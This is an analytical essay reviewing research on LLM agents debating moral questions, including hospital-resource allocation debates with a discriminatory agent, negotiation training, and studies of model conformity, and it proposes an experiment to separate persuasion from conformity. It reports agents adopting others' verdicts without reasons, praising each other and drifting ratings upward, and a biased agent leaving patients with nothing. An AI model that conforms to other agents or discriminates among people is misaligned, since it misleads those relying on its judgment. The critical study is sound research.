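The forum dilemmas have no agreed criterion for a good verdict. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, designed a debate with a result they could score. Two agents allocate intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. One agent receives passages from a philosophical work that supports a particular moral view, such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* or Mill's *Utilitarianism*. The other either receives no moral instructions or is told to discriminate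 by race, age, gender, wealth and citizenship. The study comprised 600 debates of three rounds each, covering 50 groups of patients, six moral views and two kinds of partner. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

Such a debate tests moral views only if they recommend different allocations. If hunger were all that mattered in dividing a cake, for instance, a utilitarian and a follower of maximin might both give the hungriest person the largest piece. Chaki and colleagues therefore require that no single allocation be best by every criterion. Writing Bₘ for the set of allocations that are best by criterion m, the condition is

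B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ B_M = ∅.

The tax example meets this condition because T1 is the only utilitarian choice and T2 is the only maximin choice. The condition still allows some of the criteria to lead to the same choice.

Chaki and colleagues try to prove that a more complicated cake problem meets the condition. One of the six people, Alex, enjoys each extra slice more than the last. Another, Eli, doesn't care about cake but values being given a piece, however small. They argue that Alex gets the whole cake under the utilitarian criterion, whereas Eli must get something under maximin. But giving Eli a crumb would add Eli's entire benefit to the total and reduce Alex's by almost nothing, so Eli would get something under the utilitarian criterion too. The two criteria may well divide the rest of the cake differently, but this proof doesn't establish that.

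It is also unclear how often the criteria disagree in the hospital. A patient's utility is the share of their needs for which they receive anything at all:

utility = (number of needs with a non-zero allocation) / (number of needs).

One unit of a medicine therefore counts as much as fifteen. In the paper's example group, the hospital has enough ventilators and operations for everyone who needs them, and it can divide medicines and nursing hours into small amounts. The only real conflict is over intensive care beds, because five patients need one and there are only three. Two of the five patients have four needs each, so going without a bed leaves them with 3/4 of their needs met. The other three have three needs each and would fall to 2/3. Maximin therefore refuses beds to the two patients with four needs.

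The utilitarian measure multiplies each patient's utility by their chance of survival and adds up the results. If all the patients had the same chance, it would lead to the same allocation as maximin, since losing one of four needs reduces a patient's utility less than losing one of three. The two criteria disagree only when the chances differ enough. Chaki and colleagues drew those chances at random and don't report checking that the criteria disagreed in each group.

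### Checking the claims about fairness

The table gives the average score on the Rawlsian measure, which is the utility of the worst-off patient. Each agent has its own score because each proposed its own final allocation.

| Moral view given to agent A | Agent A, with neutral partner | Neutral partner | Agent A, with biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
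| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and care ethics emphasises relationships and dependency. The sixth view, libertarianism, is missing from the reported results.

Giving an agent a moral text did not make it the best at meeting that text's criterion. With a neutral partner, the Rawlsian agent scored 0.668 on its own measure, below the prioritarian, care-ethics and egalitarian agents. The utilitarian agent scored 5.170 on the utilitarian measure, below the prioritarian agent's 5.541. Chaki and colleagues suggest the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarian views.

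The way the agents received their instructions may be enough to explain it. Each agent got five passages of philosophy per round and had to work out what they implied for allocating beds and medicines, without seeing the formula used to score its answers. In the debate that the paper prints in full, the search terms for the utilitarian agent's passages included "maximin" and "worst-off protection", which concern helping the worst-off rather than maximising total welfare.

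The utilitarian scores are also inconsistent with the stated method. According to the paper, each patient's chance of survival was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Eight such chances add up to about 4 on average, and the utilitarian score can't exceed their sum, yet all the reported averages are above 4.2. Either the chances came from a higher range or the scores are wrong.

The biased agent scored 0.061 against a Rawlsian opponent, which means that most of its final allocations left somebody with nothing. Against a prioritarian opponent, it scored 0.503. Its discriminatory instructions were the same in both cases, so the opponent apparently made a difference. But the paper gives no average for the biased agent on its own or in the first round, so we can't tell how much any of the debates moderated it. The biased agent also affected its opponent, since the Rawlsian agent scored lower with a biased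 partner (0.593) than with a neutral one (0.668).

Chaki and colleagues make the stronger claim that the joint final allocation can meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have reached alone, but they report no scores for a joint allocation. A hospital can carry out only one plan, and the two final proposals, which scored 0.593 and 0.061, don't determine which. In one example, the biased agent at first gave four patients nothing. By the end it offered one of them a little medicine and nursing but no surgery, while the egalitarian agent still included the operation. Chaki and colleagues attribute such disagreements to Arrow's theorem, but the theorem is about rules for combining rankings and doesn't predict that two agents will fail to agree on a plan.

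The debate printed in full, between a utilitarian agent and a neutral one, made the outcome worse. The agents soon agreed on beds, ventilators and surgery, but kept giving medicine to more patients without taking any from others. Their final plans used 50 and 53 units of a medicine, but the hospital had only 45. The worst-off patient's utility fell from 0.50 in agent A's first plan to 0.25. Chaki and colleagues present this as a negative example and conclude that such systems need a way to enforce resource limits. A simple program could do that by rejecting any plan that exceeds the supply before the agents discuss its merits.

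### Training models to negotiate

Researchers can train models to deliberate instead of giving ready-made models a moral text. Anantaprayoon and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Negotiate*. According to Chaki and colleagues, two agents built from the same model negotiate over invented moral dilemmas, and reinforcement learning rewards progress towards an abstract goal called Collective Agency. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to the same problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score better than the others.

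This approach could teach agents to look for compromises that an untrained model would miss. But the designers gave both sides the same goal, while agents in the hospital debates have different goals, which is a harder problem. Training alone also can't make agents respond to good reasons, because the algorithm will reinforce giving way quickly as readily as finding a good argument if both earn the same reward.

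### Reasons or conformity

An agent may come to agree with others because the content of an argument changes its verdict, or it may conform, adopting their verdict because they hold it, whatever their arguments. Conformity can be sensible. If three doctors have examined a patient separately and reached the same diagnosis, a fourth has grounds to take it seriously before hearing their reasons. Agreement among three copies of one language model is much weaker evidence, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

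Language models can converge on an option without having reasons to prefer it. In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of up to 1,000 agents converged on arbitrary options without exchanging arguments. No option was better than another, so the agents could go only on what the others had chosen. The result is a convention in Lewis's sense, like driving on the left. In a moral debate, however, models also have arguments to consider.

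In the parallel version of the forum debates, GPT-4.1 gave its own verdict, then read Claude's verdict and explanation, and changed its mind in only 3.1% of the dilemmas. In the sequential version, it read the same kind of explanation from Claude before giving a verdict, and nearly always agreed. If the quality of Claude's reasons had been decisive, it should have mattered much less whether GPT-4.1 read them before or after its first answer. But Sachdeva and van Nuenen can't say how much of the agreement was conformity in the strict sense, because every verdict came with an explanation, and their conformity number also includes cases where the explanation persuaded the model.

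Neither account neatly fits the debates about sacrificing one person for others. Copies of the same model start with the same distribution of ratings, so if each copy only moved towards the others, the ratings within a group would converge, but the average over many groups would stay about the same. The average rose, so something else must have raised it. One-sided arguments could have done this, or a habit of responding to each rating with a slightly higher one.

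In a transcript printed by Keshmirian and colleagues, two agents discuss a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children to be killed, or lose both. Their ratings run 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. The early increases come with new considerations, such as the parent acting under coercion. Later messages mostly repeat earlier points and praise the other agent's contribution. One agent proposes a higher score because the current one might underestimate the complexity of the case, but a complex case could equally deserve a lower score. One agent then raises its rating to 7 in private, so it isn't merely being polite to the other. However, it has just reread the whole discussion and may be continuing the upward pattern.

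The group messages also contained fewer of the words and phrases that mark reasoning than the solo answers did. One classifier labelled 33% of the group messages as expressing approval, compared with 12% of the solo answers. Keshmirian and colleagues describe the discussions as more impoverished than the solo reasoning.

Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, reports that models tend towards consensus even when they aren't told to seek it. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, debated 362 controversial topics from the forum Change My View. One played an analyst who relies on evidence and seeks the truth, and the other played an ethicist who wants to persuade. A third agent served as a neutral moderator. A program then converted each agent's final position into a list of numbers and measured how similar the two lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The average similarity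 was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

These high figures measure how similar the texts are, not whether the agents agree. "The state should ban this" and "the state should not ban this" have almost the same words and subject, so they may score highly too. The arguments became more alike after the first round, which is better evidence of convergence, although two opponents who focus on one disputed point would also sound more alike.

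In a second experiment, Reza had two copies of gpt-oss-20B play contrarians on 100 topics. The debaters' final positions were more similar when the moderator's role was to build consensus than when it was neutral. Their self-reported confidence and mental effort did not change. A mediator can bring people together by pressing them to settle or by pointing out reasons they have overlooked, and these results are compatible with either.

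### An experiment to separate the two

To tell whether a model is responding to reasons or conforming, an experiment has to vary the arguments the model sees independently of the verdicts it sees. Suppose a model gives a verdict on each of many dilemmas. For each dilemma, the experimenters then show it one of five messages, chosen at random, and ask for a second verdict. The percentages are invented to show how to interpret the results.

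| Message before the second verdict | Model changes its verdict |
|---|---|
| only a request to reconsider | 4% |
| another agent's opposing verdict, without reasons | 24% |
| the same verdict with a long but irrelevant explanation | 26% |
| the same verdict with a relevant argument | 34% |
| the relevant argument alone, with no speaker or verdict | 12% |

In this example, the opposing verdict alone adds 20 percentage points to the 4% rate of change that would have occurred anyway. An irrelevant explanation adds 2 more, perhaps because a long answer sounds confident. Making the explanation relevant adds another 8, the same as the argument adds on its own. Most of the changes would then be due to conformity. If the second row showed 5% and the fourth 34%, most would be due to reasons.

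The last row can't rule out social influence entirely, because an argument usually reveals which verdict it supports, and the model may guess that somebody holds it. A further test avoids this problem by defeating the argument while keeping the verdicts the same. In the care-home example, suppose a model first wants to tell the daughter about the fall, then changes its mind when another agent says that the resident has withdrawn her consent. The experimenters then reveal that the note recording the withdrawal belongs in a different resident's file, while the other agent repeats its verdict. In Dung's framework, the case for telling the daughter is acceptable again. The model should return to its first verdict if the argument had changed its mind, but not if it was following the other agent.

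A model such as GPT-4.1 might stick to its latest verdict only because it had already given it, which could spoil this test. A second group of models should therefore read the entire exchange before giving any verdict. The experimenters would also need to vary the number of agents separately from the number of arguments. If three agents repeating one argument sway a model more than a single agent giving three different arguments does, the model is responding more to the number of agents than to what they say.

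The test relies on facts that make an argument fail, so no one has to decide which verdict is morally right. It would also need little new software, because each model's answer in the forum debates already separates the verdict from the explanation. A program could remove or replace either part before passing the answer on.
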